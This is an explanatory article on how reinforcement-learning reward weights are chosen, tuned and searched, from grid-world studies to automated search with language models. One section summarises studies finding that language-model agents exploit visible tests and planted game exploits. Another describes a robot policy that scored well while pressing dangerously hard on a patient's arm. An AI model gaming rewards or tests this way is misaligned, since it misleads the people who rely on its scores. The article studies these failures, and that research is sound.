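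The discount factor is part of the objective, so some of this disagreement is expected. A reward ten steps away keeps 90 per cent of its value at a discount factor of 0.99, 11 per cent at 0.8 and 0.1 per cent at 0.5. At 0.5, distant food is worth almost nothing to the agent, which may need a reward for quenching its thirst on the way. The best reward at 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which ignores thirst. At 0.5 it was [−1, −1, 0, 1], which gives 0 when the agent is thirsty but not hungry and 1 when it is neither.

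Other failures probably come from the learning process. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged about 94,000 at a discount factor of 0.8 and 13,000 at 0.99, over 1,000 runs each. Losing 1 at every step forever adds up to −5 at 0.8 and −100 at 0.99. If the agent's estimates start near zero, they are too high, which keeps it trying new actions, as in the shaping experiments described earlier. The estimates take far longer to fall to −100 than to −5, so at 0.99 the agent may spend most of its training exploring. Booth and colleagues did not test this explanation.

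They call a reward r₁ overfit to a set of contexts if another reward r₂ exists such that

in those contexts: average task metric with r₁ > average task metric with r₂
over all relevant contexts: average task metric with r₁ < average task metric with r₂

The term "overfitting" comes from machine learning on fixed data, where a model overfits if it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Here the reward corresponds to the model, and the contexts correspond to the data.

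Overfitting can also distort research on algorithms. If a team tunes its reward with a new component of the algorithm switched on, performance may fall when the team switches it off, either because the component is useful or because the reward suits the version that includes it. The same problem can arise when a new method is compared with an older one under a reward tuned for the new method.

The near-zero correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. Each score is an average of only ten runs, so rewards of similar quality can swap ranks by chance. The published correlations don't include a comparison between two batches of runs in the same context, which would show how high τ could get. The evidence also comes from one small task and a coarse grid of values. Still, noise can't explain the extreme cases, which held up when Booth's team repeated them. The walking robots described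 earlier are a more realistic example, since a reward tuned for Raibo made the heavier ANYmal C follow commands poorly.

One reward did transfer. The task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best of the 107 for both PPO and A2C. Designers can use the plain metric only if their algorithm can learn from it, and algorithms often can't outside a small grid.

### Moving the food further from the water

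Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people to design a reward for this task. The participants were mostly doctoral students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The first 12 struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 got a 4-by-4 grid. Food and water lay in two randomly chosen corners, and the reward was supposed to work whichever corners they were in.

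The researchers checked each reward by calculating a near-optimal policy for it directly, without trial-and-error learning. They counted a reward as valid for a layout if an agent following this policy went hungry no more often than one following the best policy for the task metric. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83 per cent) were valid when food and water were in the closest corners, and 14 (47 per cent) were valid when they were as far apart as possible. Because the check involves no learning, only the layout can explain the difference.

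One participant submitted the reward function [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. An agent that keeps drinking at the water is hungry but hardly ever thirsty, so it earns close to 0.5 per step. An agent that goes back and forth between food and water earns 1 per step while it eats, but it must return to the water each time it becomes thirsty, and it loses 0.05 on every step of that walk. By a rough calculation, going back and forth averages about 0.6 per step when food and water are three steps apart, and just under 0.4 when they are nine steps apart. The best policy therefore eats in the first layout and stays at the water in the second. With the task metric as the reward, staying at the water earns nothing in either layout.

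Weights can also fail when the task changes. The completion bonus of 8 worked on the simulated arm for button pressing but not for tracking.

In the same study, Booth's team looked for overfitting to algorithms. They took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was valid in the easy layout, and trained agents on all of their rewards with DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 (68 per cent), an earlier reward beat the final one by at least 20,000 with at least one algorithm.

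This is a looser test than the definition above. Over 5,000 episodes, 20,000 is only four steps per episode. Participants tried about four rewards each, so a typical final choice had to hold up in nine comparisons. The test also leaves out the participant's chosen algorithm and settings, so it doesn't show that the final reward was better with those. The 68 per cent shows that people's final reward is often not their best one for other algorithms, but it doesn't show that tuning caused this.

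In one case, the scale of the reward may have mattered more than its balance. A participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Dividing the submitted reward by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the earlier one. Neural networks can have trouble learning from very large rewards.

### Treating the written weights as evidence

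If a reward is reliable only where its designer tried it, an agent could take that into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their version of this idea inverse reward design. In their example, an engineer who has only dirt paths and lawns in mind programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, for which the engineer never chose a weight, and if it follows the reward as written, it may drive straight through.

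The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let w stand for the weights that Alice really wants. Let φ (phi) be the list of what the robot encounters on average when it follows her written weights in training, such as the number of squares of each terrain. The product w·φ multiplies each entry by its true weight and adds up the results, so it measures how good that behaviour really is. The probability that Alice writes a particular reward is then

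P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β·w·φ)

A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of the true weights:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w)·exp(β·w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief about the weights w before it sees the reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β·w·φ) over all the rewards that Alice could have written. Without Z(w), the calculation would favour weights that give every behaviour a high score.

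Suppose the robot crosses six squares of dirt and two of grass in training and then reaches the target. In that case

w·φ = w_target + 6·w_dirt + 2·w_grass + 0·w_lava

The training map has no lava, so the last entry of φ, which corresponds to lava, is zero for every reward Alice might have written. The weight on lava therefore disappears from both exp(β·w·φ) and Z(w), and the robot remains as uncertain about that weight as before. The robot learns about dirt and grass because their weights affected its behaviour in training.

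A robot that is uncertain about the weights may still cross the lava if it maximises expected reward, because it plans with the average of the possible weights, and the average for lava might be harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample possible weights and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. If one sampled weight for lava is −5, crossing two lava squares could reduce the reward by 10, so a short detour over dirt looks better.

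The experiments used small maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps also had 5 per cent lava. Robots that used the inference entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. The method still helped when the written reward was a weighted sum of those measurements. It worked less well when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for a target.

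The same reasoning applies to the food-and-water task. When the food and water are close together, the rewards [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] and [0, 0, 1, 1] lead to equally good behaviour, so an agent that treats the reward as written for that layout can't infer which one the designer meant. It should be uncertain whether to stay at the water when the food is far away, unlike an agent that takes the written reward literally.

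The worst-case rule makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot ask the designer in such cases. The inference is also slow in complex environments because it requires solving many planning problems, and it can only consider true rewards that are weighted sums of the available features.

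The assumption about designers may be unrealistic. In the experts' study, five of the 30 rewards were invalid even in the easiest layout. The method allows for occasional mistakes but treats them as random, although many people may make the same one.

Later research has used the idea in several ways. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let designers write a separate reward for each environment and infer one true reward from all of them. He and Dragan (2021) search for environments in which the current reward would lead to bad behaviour, so that the designer can revise it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, drop the assumption that the written reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour. They keep the written reward and learn a correction:

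repaired reward = written reward + correction

The method trains a policy on the current reward, compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and collects preferences between the two. It then adjusts the correction to fit these preferences. The method is designed to leave the written reward unchanged where it already ranks two examples correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the method favours lowering the reward for the bad behaviour over raising the reward for the good one, because designers more often reward something too much than too little. In tests with faulty rewards, the method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

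### When a more capable agent makes a wrong weight worse

In 2022, Pan and colleagues studied how faulty rewards affect agents of different ability. Some of these rewards had the right terms with the wrong weights. The researchers varied the size of the agent's neural network, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more of the written reward and less of the true one. Sometimes the true reward dropped sharply once ability passed a threshold.

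A made-up example shows how such a threshold can arise. A warehouse robot can take a safe route, which earns 0, or squeeze through a gap between shelves. Getting through saves time worth 2 but scratches the shelves, which really costs 6. The designer gave scratches a weight of only 1. Getting stuck costs 3. If the robot gets through with probability p, the written reward for trying the gap is

p·(2 − 1) − 3·(1 − p) = 4p − 3

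This is positive only if p is above 0.75. A clumsy robot therefore learns to take the safe route, and the wrong weight does no harm. Once the robot can get through the gap more than 75% of the time, it switches to that route, and the true reward falls from 0 to nearly −4. Testing the weights on the clumsy robot would not have revealed this problem.

A wrong weight can also do less harm when the agent is more capable. For example, the low crash penalties in the self-driving rewards mattered mainly for cars that couldn't finish the route without crashing. More ability therefore helps when the best policy under the written reward is acceptable and agents fall back on bad behaviour only because they can't carry out that policy. It hurts when the bad behaviour is the best policy under that reward and takes skill to carry out.

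Recent tests on language models point in both directions:

- *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained models on text versions of small grid worlds in which the visible reward leaves out a safety goal. Training raised the visible reward but did not improve safety, and sometimes reduced it. Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.
- *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents tests they could see and judged them on tests they couldn't. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between the two, though even the strongest had some gap.
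- *EvilGenie* (2025), also on programming, found less reward hacking among the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models, but no significant trend over time across all the models it tested.
- *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) placed detectable exploits in text games. Most models used them more often as the games became harder.

The programming and game results fit the idea that models exploit a reward as a fallback when they can't do the task properly. A model that can write a correct program gains less from writing one that only passes the visible tests, and harder games have fewer legitimate ways to win. In the grid worlds, ignoring the safety goal doesn't lower the visible reward, so a larger model gains nothing by behaving better. But these studies look at exploits and missing goals, not wrong weights. *SpecBench* and *EvilGenie* also compare finished models that differ in much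 more than ability. The studies therefore don't show how often Pan and colleagues' result holds when only the reward's weights are wrong.

### Studies in which the weights hardly mattered

Several 2026 studies changed the weights and saw little effect. In *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, Deng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, with reward terms for a correct answer, correct reasoning steps and the right format. They tried several combinations of weights of 1 and 2. Scores on each of five benchmarks varied by at most 0.6 percentage points, and they concluded that the method is insensitive to the weights.

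In another experiment, however, they removed the term for correct reasoning steps, which amounts to setting its weight to zero, and scores fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points. Including the term therefore helped, even though doubling its weight made little difference.

*ProSR* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern more clearly. Its model answers questions about where things are in a picture. A correct answer earns 1, and there are two penalties. The first applies if the model gives the same answer, with a similar pattern of uncertainty, when the picture is blank. The second applies if the model's uncertainty rises again towards the end of its reasoning. The table combines two of the paper's experiments. In each, one penalty's weight varies while the other's stays at 0.1.

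| Weight | Blank-picture penalty: average accuracy (%) | Same answer without the picture (%) | Late-uncertainty penalty: average accuracy (%) | Late rise in uncertainty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.4 | 52.3 | 67.1 | 10.8 |
| 0.05 | 68.5 | 35.6 | 68.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.10 | 69.3 | 33.8 | 69.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.20 | 69.0 | 34.5 | 69.1 | 0.5 |

Most of the gain comes between weights of 0 and 0.05. Increasing either weight fourfold from there changes average accuracy by at most 0.8 points. The share of answers with a late rise in uncertainty still changes from 1.9 to 0.2 per cent, but on 480 test questions that is only about nine answers versus one.

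*LatentWeave* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusted a fixed model's internal state while it answered each question, rather than training a policy. A score combining four yes-or-no checks guided the adjustments. Across four combinations of weights, with the weight on correctness ranging from 0.15 to 0.70, accuracy varied by 1.5 points on one benchmark and 1.7 on another, and was lowest when correctness had the least weight. Removing the correctness check lowered accuracy by about 1.8 points on two other benchmarks.

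### What separates these cases from the failures

These studies tried a much narrower range of weights than the grid-world experiments. Deng's team varied each weight by a factor of two, Li's by four and Meng's by less than five, and none of them reversed a weight's sign. In the grid world, values of the same sign could differ by a factor of 20, and a penalty in one reward could be a bonus in another. The simulated arm also worked across large changes in its effort weight, but failed once the weight was high enough.

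The language-model terms are also similar in size and bounded. In *ProSR*, each penalty is between 0 and 1 before weighting, so even with a weight of 0.2 it can't outweigh the reward for a correct answer. The fixed per-token length penalty from the earlier section has no upper limit, so on a long answer it can outweigh that reward.

Most importantly, the terms hardly conflict. Correct reasoning steps usually lead to correct answers, and a model that attends to the picture answers more questions about it correctly. Deng and colleagues found that their rewards for correct steps and correct answers rose together during training. A policy that does well on every term stays the best under a wide range of weights. By contrast, length and accuracy conflict on hard questions, as effort and speed do when moving an arm, so the weights determine the trade-off between them.

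The choice of task metric also matters, because all three studies mainly report accuracy, which may stay the same while other behaviour changes. The late rise in uncertainty is a small example, and the arm that pressed every button with the back of its hand is a more obvious one. The group normalisation described earlier can also hide a change in weights.

The 2026 studies changed the weights and kept the model, the algorithm and the data fixed, whereas Booth and colleagues kept the rewards fixed and changed the context. A wide range of workable weights in one context gives a designer some room for error in the next, but the range can move. For example, the constant-speed arm's limit on the effort weight fell when the target was further away.

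## How are weights tuned, by people and by machines?

When a reward function stops working in a new setting, most designers find new weights by trial and error. They train a policy, watch what it does, change the reward and train again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92 per cent of them had designed their latest reward this way. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms by hand until the car learned to drive acceptably.

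Trial and error catches gross mistakes. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving rewards, perhaps because the designers had noticed them during training and removed them. But it is slow. When each run takes 12 to 72 hours, the designer of a simulated arm can try two to 14 rewards a week, running them one at a time. Designers also test their weights only under the conditions they are using, which can cause the overfitting described in the previous section. Even the final run may differ from those conditions, since Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the trial ones.

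They see two good reasons to change a reward after watching an agent. The designer may be adjusting a separate shaping term, which is only a training aid, or may have learned something from the agent's behaviour about what they want.

### How experts choose the numbers

The 30 experts who designed a reward for the food-and-water grid talked aloud while they worked, so Booth and colleagues could analyse their reasoning as well as their results. The experts tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and only two kept their first. Although all the available algorithms could learn from the plain task metric, 97 per cent of the experts added some form of shaping.

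Half of the participants pointed out a specific error at least once before changing the reward. One realised, for example, that a large penalty for being hungry and thirsty also punished the agent for walking back to the water. Participants had weaker reasons for other choices. One had "heard that reward scaling is pretty important", and another gave one of the four situations "some arbitrary small value".

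Most of the experts (83 per cent) ranked the situations from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. The participant whom the study calls P25 reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than of hunger. This led to the following reward:

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| only hungry | 0.3 |
| only thirsty | −0.35 |
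| neither | 1 |

The numbers match the ranking, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. An agent that does this is always hungry but only occasionally thirsty, so it averages about 0.2 per step. To eat, an agent must walk to the food. It becomes thirsty after ten steps on average, and then loses 1 on every step of the walk back. By a rough calculation, going back and forth averages slightly less than zero per step when the food is nine steps from the water, and about 0.3 when it is three steps away, so P25's reward might still have worked in the easiest layout.

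Only 30 per cent of the experts mentioned how rewards add up over time. One of them, P23, warned against giving the agent a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because it would stay at the water to collect the reward. Yet P23's own reward function, described in the previous section, failed in exactly this way when the food was far away. Designers evidently need to estimate what a tempting bad policy would earn, as well as know that rewards accumulate.

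People without training can write rewards reasonably well when accumulation matters less. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, showed 15 non-experts videos of simple tasks, such as a robot moving a suitcase, and asked them to specify what would produce that behaviour. Their rewards were correct in 47 per cent of cases. Their goals, which listed the facts that should be true at the end, were correct in 18 per cent, often because they included a passing stage such as the robot holding the suitcase. In a follow-up with five people, the videos showed more clearly when a fact stopped being true, and 67 per cent of rewards and 73 per cent of goals were correct. In the main study, writing a reward took nearly twice as long as writing a goal, and participants found it more demanding. Rani and colleagues call their results preliminary. The agents in these tasks could not get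 stuck in loops, so a mistake like drinking for ever had little chance to arise.

### Checking a reward without training

Designers could try many more weights if they could reject bad ones before training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a record of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. A person compares pairs of recorded trajectories, or of mixtures of them, and says which is better. The reward function's returns give a second set of comparisons, and the coefficient measures how well the two sets agree:

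coefficient = (A − D) / √((A + D + T_r)·(A + D + T_p))

A is the number of pairs that have the same order under the person's judgment and the reward, and D is the number that have opposite orders. T_r is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and T_p is the number tied only under the person's judgment. Without ties, the formula reduces to (A − D)/(A + D). This is the same Kendall's τ that Booth's team used to compare rankings of rewards, so 1 means full agreement and −1 means every comparison is reversed.

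For example, suppose a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A car that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks this risky car above a parked one, while most people would prefer the parked car. These four options form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

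The check doesn't need a true reward. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the coefficient, and adding potential-based shaping doesn't change it either if the trajectories in each pair have the same starting conditions. Both results are for tasks that never end, and they are useful because neither change affects which policy is best.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly picked the better of two rewards for the food-and-water grid. They picked correctly 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient, 93 per cent with it, and 95 per cent when they also saw a plot of the two rankings. They also reported less mental effort and seemed to work faster, but the difference in speed was not statistically significant, and the timings left out the time needed to rank the trajectories.

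This test was favourable because the researchers used the same task metric to rank the trajectories, in place of an expert, and to decide which reward was better. The choices were also quite stark, since in 11 of the 12 pairs the worse reward produced agents that averaged fewer than two steps without hunger out of 200. The researchers used only 12 trajectories, and in this task coefficients from samples of that size correlated at 0.83 with coefficients from 1,200. A larger task may need more trajectories.

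### Tuning eight weights for a lunar lander

In January 2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reported a harder test, in which another 11 practitioners tuned a reward for Lunar Lander, a simple simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. The reward had eight weights, covering distance to the pad, speed, tilt, leg contact, two kinds of engine use, crashing and landing safely. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips, of which participants saw 15. All participants could see the return their current weights gave each clip in a pair. Six also saw the coefficient, updated after each change.

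The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights. Agents landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts on average if the participant had seen the coefficient, and in 20 per cent if not. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the comparison included only 11 people, and one person's weights produced every successful landing in the group without the coefficient. Participants with the coefficient reported a 30 per cent lower workload, though they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

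The individual results also show how the coefficient can mislead. The table gives the weights of three participants, and only B and C saw the coefficient.

| Weight on | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| change in distance to the pad | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| change in speed | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| change in tilt | −1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| gaining leg contact | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| side engine, each step | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| main engine, each step | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
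| crash | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| safe landing | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| **Coefficient** | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| **Landings on the pad (%)** | 0 | 100 | 17 |

C's reward function had the highest coefficient of the three but rewarded only a safe landing. Such a sparse reward can rank recorded flights well and still be hard to learn from. The coefficient measures agreement about what is good, not how easily an agent can learn from the reward.

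A's weights are close to B's and have a slightly higher coefficient, but the agents trained on them never landed on the pad. One possible reason is the engine penalty, which adds up to 20 when the main engine runs for 200 steps, as much as the difference between landing and crashing. Muslimani and colleagues did not test this explanation. The comparison also covers only recorded flights, while an agent trained to maximise reward may find behaviour that appears in none of them. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using varied trajectories for this reason, but no sample can include everything an agent might find.

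### Learning the weights from comparisons

Since tuning was still laborious with the coefficient, Muslimani and colleagues also let a program adjust the weights to agree with the expert. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for this because it changes in jumps, when a pair switches from disagreement to agreement. They replaced it with a smooth version:

objective = average over pairs of y·tanh(G₁ − G₂)

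G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the expert preferred the first and −1 otherwise. The tanh function turns any difference into a number between −1 and 1. The program changes the weights in small steps to increase the objective.

Agents trained with weights learned from the expert's 148 comparisons landed on the pad in 70 per cent of attempts. This roughly matched the results of the participants who had the coefficient, and it required no hand-tuning. The standard method of learning from preferences reached 50 per cent, though the difference could be chance. The reward supplied with Lunar Lander reached 100 per cent, so weights that people have already worked out can still be better than learned ones.

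The new method did better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers used 1,429 comparisons of lap times to learn a single weight, on progress along the track. It raised the weight from the default of 1 to 7, and the average best lap fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. The standard method lowered the weight to 0.5, and laps became slightly slower.

Muslimani and colleagues trace this difference to pairs that the reward ranked wrongly. In the standard method, these pairs continue to influence the weight, and here they cancelled out the influence of the correctly ranked pairs. The tanh function is nearly flat for large differences, so a badly misranked pair has almost no influence. This helps when the expert made a mistake, but it could also hide evidence that the reward lacks a term the expert cares about.

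### Searching by training many policies

A program can also automate trial and error itself. It then has to solve the designer's problem from the first section, which researchers call the reward design problem:

best reward = the R that maximises E[F(A(R))]

Here R is a candidate reward, A(R) is the policy that training produces with it, and F is the task metric. E is the average over the randomness in training. The problem is hard because each evaluation of F requires a complete training run.

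The experiment by Singh and colleagues in the first section solved a small version of this problem by testing all 3,240 candidate rewards. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, researchers then looked for search methods that needed less computation. In 2010, Niekum, Barto and Spector evolved small reward programs, keeping and varying the better ones, while Sorg, Lewis and Singh improved a reward by gradient steps as the agent acted. In 2019, Faust and colleagues tuned the weights of ready-made terms on a large scale, an approach called AutoRL. Searching over whole programs took very many evaluations, and the methods that took fewer required either terms supplied by the designer or access to how the agent plans.

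AutoRL usually finds a reward first and then tunes the algorithm's settings with that reward fixed. Booth and colleagues point out that this is a problem if the best reward depends on those settings, as it did in their experiments. In that case, it may be better to search for both together.

Language models could propose plausible candidate rewards from the start. In *Language to Rewards* (2023), a model only set the weights of predefined terms. Eureka, released by Ma and colleagues the same year, had a model write the whole reward function as code. The model reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes a batch of candidate rewards. Eureka trains a policy with each and keeps the reward whose policy does best on the task. It then gives the model a summary of how the value of each term changed during training, and the model writes the next batch.

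In the button-pressing run from the first section, for example, the reward had terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred. If one of these terms hardly changes during training, its weight may be too small to affect the policy. The summary gives the model some of the information a human designer would get from training curves.

Later methods changed parts of this loop:

- REvolve keeps several groups of rewards and combines the better ones. In its original form, people compare videos of the resulting behaviour.
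- RF-Agent arranges the rewards in a search tree, so it can return to an earlier idea.
- CARD checks whether a new reward ranks stored successes above stored failures, and trains only if it does.
- R* refits the numbers in a reward to comparisons between pieces of behaviour, much as the smooth alignment coefficient does.
- RDA has a model that can interpret images judge the policy, so it needs no task metric during the search.

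### Which parts of the search help?

Each of these methods came with its own tasks, training set-up and language model, so their published results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, introduced a benchmark called BIRD to test them under the same conditions. It implements 14 methods and compares six: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, CARD and RDA. The comparison covers up to 21 simulated robot tasks, from opening a drawer to feeding a patient. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Except with CARD, each search had five rounds of eight rewards, training 40 policies in total. For the simulated arm, the same search would take between 20 and 120 days if the policies were trained one at a time.

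REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the humanoid tasks. The other methods were hard to tell apart. CARD trained about a tenth as much as the others and did worse, but by less than the difference in training would suggest.

The gains shrank in later rounds. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and after the first round the model mainly adjusted the coefficients, as the driving teams had done by hand, instead of changing the structure. The researchers also tried dividing a fixed total of 16 rewards in different ways, from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The split made little difference on seven of ten tasks, but a single round did worst on the other three, so feedback seems to matter mainly when the first batch hasn't already solved the task.

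These revisions did not bring the rewards closer to the ones supplied with the simulators. The researchers measured closeness with a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. A distance of 0 means that two rewards have the same best policies, and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On the ten tasks with a single robot arm, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. The distance also had almost no correlation with how well the policies did. At least on these tasks, a designer therefore doesn't seem to need the benchmark's weights to get a good policy.

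The researchers then switched on 30 design choices one at a time in Eureka, RDA and CARD, using nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- scoring each reward by task success
- letting the model see the last four turns of its conversation

Adding tips on reward design to the prompt, providing the simulator's source code and keeping a larger population of surviving rewards had no clear benefit. They may still have small effects, which nine tasks are too few to reveal. Some of the four choices that seemed to help could have done so by luck, because with 30 choices and 95 per cent intervals, about one useless choice would be expected to look helpful.

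### A better recipe from a small search

The researchers next looked for a better search method. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks and stopped when one beat RDA by 0.21 on a success scale from 0 to 1. This configuration, ERA-U, makes five simple changes to RDA. The language model describes its design before writing the code, and the search tests the best version of each policy. The judge receives numbers from the simulation as well as pictures, and gives a continuous score. A new reward replaces the current one only if it does better. A second recipe, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the reference reward supplied with the simulator instead of the judge's score.

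Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, and they kept those places when the researchers left out the tasks they had used for development. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA. (The paper also says that ERA-U ranks above every supervised method except REvolve, which doesn't fit with second place, so the order of those two is uncertain.)

It is less clear which of the five choices produced the gain. The version just before ERA-U was only 0.01 better than RDA. The last step added selection of the best policy version, but also turned off early stopping and roughly tripled the amount of training. The comparison between ERA-U and RDA is still fair because RDA also had the larger budget.

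For a while, the search included a check that is relevant to the alignment coefficient but was later dropped. Before training, it tested whether each reward gave a higher return to an expert demonstration than to random behaviour. It rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. Rewards written by a current language model apparently almost always pass such an easy comparison, so a useful check needs trajectories that are harder to tell apart.

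The BIRD results cover only robot control, and the researchers did not vary the language model. They also used a single learning algorithm for each group of tasks, so the rewards could be overfitted to that algorithm, as hand-tuned ones can be.

### High scores for bad behaviour

A search improves whatever it measures, but a policy can score well and still behave badly. The nine high-scoring humanoid policies from the first section all looked unnatural. In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that this is enough to cause severe pain.

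The benchmark's separate success score is the share of 1,000 steps on which the tool is in the right place and the contact force meets a set condition, so one dangerous step lowers it by only a thousandth. A designer who cares about the worst moment has to account for it directly, for example by limiting the peak force.

The two raters, who co-wrote the paper, did not know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for whether the robot had completed the task, but only 0.54 for how natural it looked. The judgement that the humanoids looked unnatural is probably reliable, since 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. The force on the patient's arm was measured, so it doesn't depend on the raters.

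Some tasks are also hard to judge from video. Raters' judgments of task completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on the robot-arm tasks, but only at 0.36 on the tasks with patients and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. Contact force and exact speed are hard to see. The image model that judges policies for RDA and ERA-U has the same difficulty, and some camera angles hid the outcome from it until human raters noticed the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of high-scoring policies were off by 0.42 on average, nearly twice its error on weaker policies. A search that relies on these ratings therefore gets less reliable guidance as its policies improve. The paper recommends giving the model quantities that video can't show, such as velocity when the task is about speed.

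## What general advice exists, and how far does it hold?

An automated search needs a simulator, a measure of success and dozens of training runs. Designers without these need advice on how to write the reward function before training starts. When Selder and colleagues began their study, they knew of no guidelines for balancing reward terms in interaction tasks. More general advice on reward functions did exist, and some of it limits the choice of weights.

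### Reward the outcome, not the method

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what the agent should achieve and leave the method to the agent. For example, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because one also rewarded for taking pieces might take them and lose the game. Designers can instead build knowledge of good play into the starting policy or value estimates. According to Knox and colleagues, Russell and Norvig give almost the same advice in the standard textbook on artificial intelligence.

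One of Sutton and Barto's case studies departs from this rule. In 2016, Reddy and colleagues trained a simulated glider to gain height in rising air. They first rewarded it at the end of each flight for altitude gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground, but it did not learn with flights of realistic length. It learned best when they rewarded it every second for the strength of the updraught around it and for how fast the updraught was strengthening.

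This reward still roughly tracks the outcome. The glider climbs at the speed of the rising air minus its sinking speed through that air. Over a whole flight, the updraught term adds up to the altitude gained plus the altitude lost to sinking, so the glider gets much the same reward as before, only earlier. The other term mostly cancels out, as potential-based shaping does, because the glider loses reward when the updraught weakens again.

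Barto also co-wrote the study by Singh and colleagues in which the best reward penalised thirst, although the designers measured only hunger. Sorg, Singh and Lewis explain in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that, more generally, a designer can benefit from giving an agent goals that differ from the designer's own if the agent has limited ability to achieve its goals. The textbook rule suits agents that can find the best policy for any reward, which trained agents often can't do.

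Whether a reward term describes the outcome or the method also depends on the task's purpose. Sutton and Barto suggest rewarding a robot arm for each object it moves, with a small penalty for jerky motion. Smooth motion is part of the outcome if the objects are fragile, but if they are bricks, the penalty is closer to a hint about method.

Even a plain outcome can be hard to measure, and the textbook rule doesn't help with the choices involved. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a car for the fraction of the route it completes, much as Jaeger and colleagues later did. A car that always stops halfway and a car that arrives on half its trips but never sets off on the others both average 0.5 per trip, although most commuters would prefer the second. Any bonus for arriving would break the tie, but its proper size depends on how much arriving matters to the passenger, who may need urgent medicine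 or just want a snack.

### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions. Failing some of them shows a definite fault, while failing others is only a reason to look more closely.

| What to look for | A failure is | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| shaping that may change the best policy | a fault | define the true reward separately, use a safe form of shaping, or remove it |
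| a ranking of two outcomes that nearly everyone would reverse | a fault | change the reward to match people's ranking |
| more tolerance of risk than people have | a fault | change the reward to match an acceptable risk |
| a bad habit that the reward encourages | a fault | remove the encouragement |
| an outcome that matters but has no term | a warning | add a term |
| two terms that measure the same outcome | a warning | remove the overlap |
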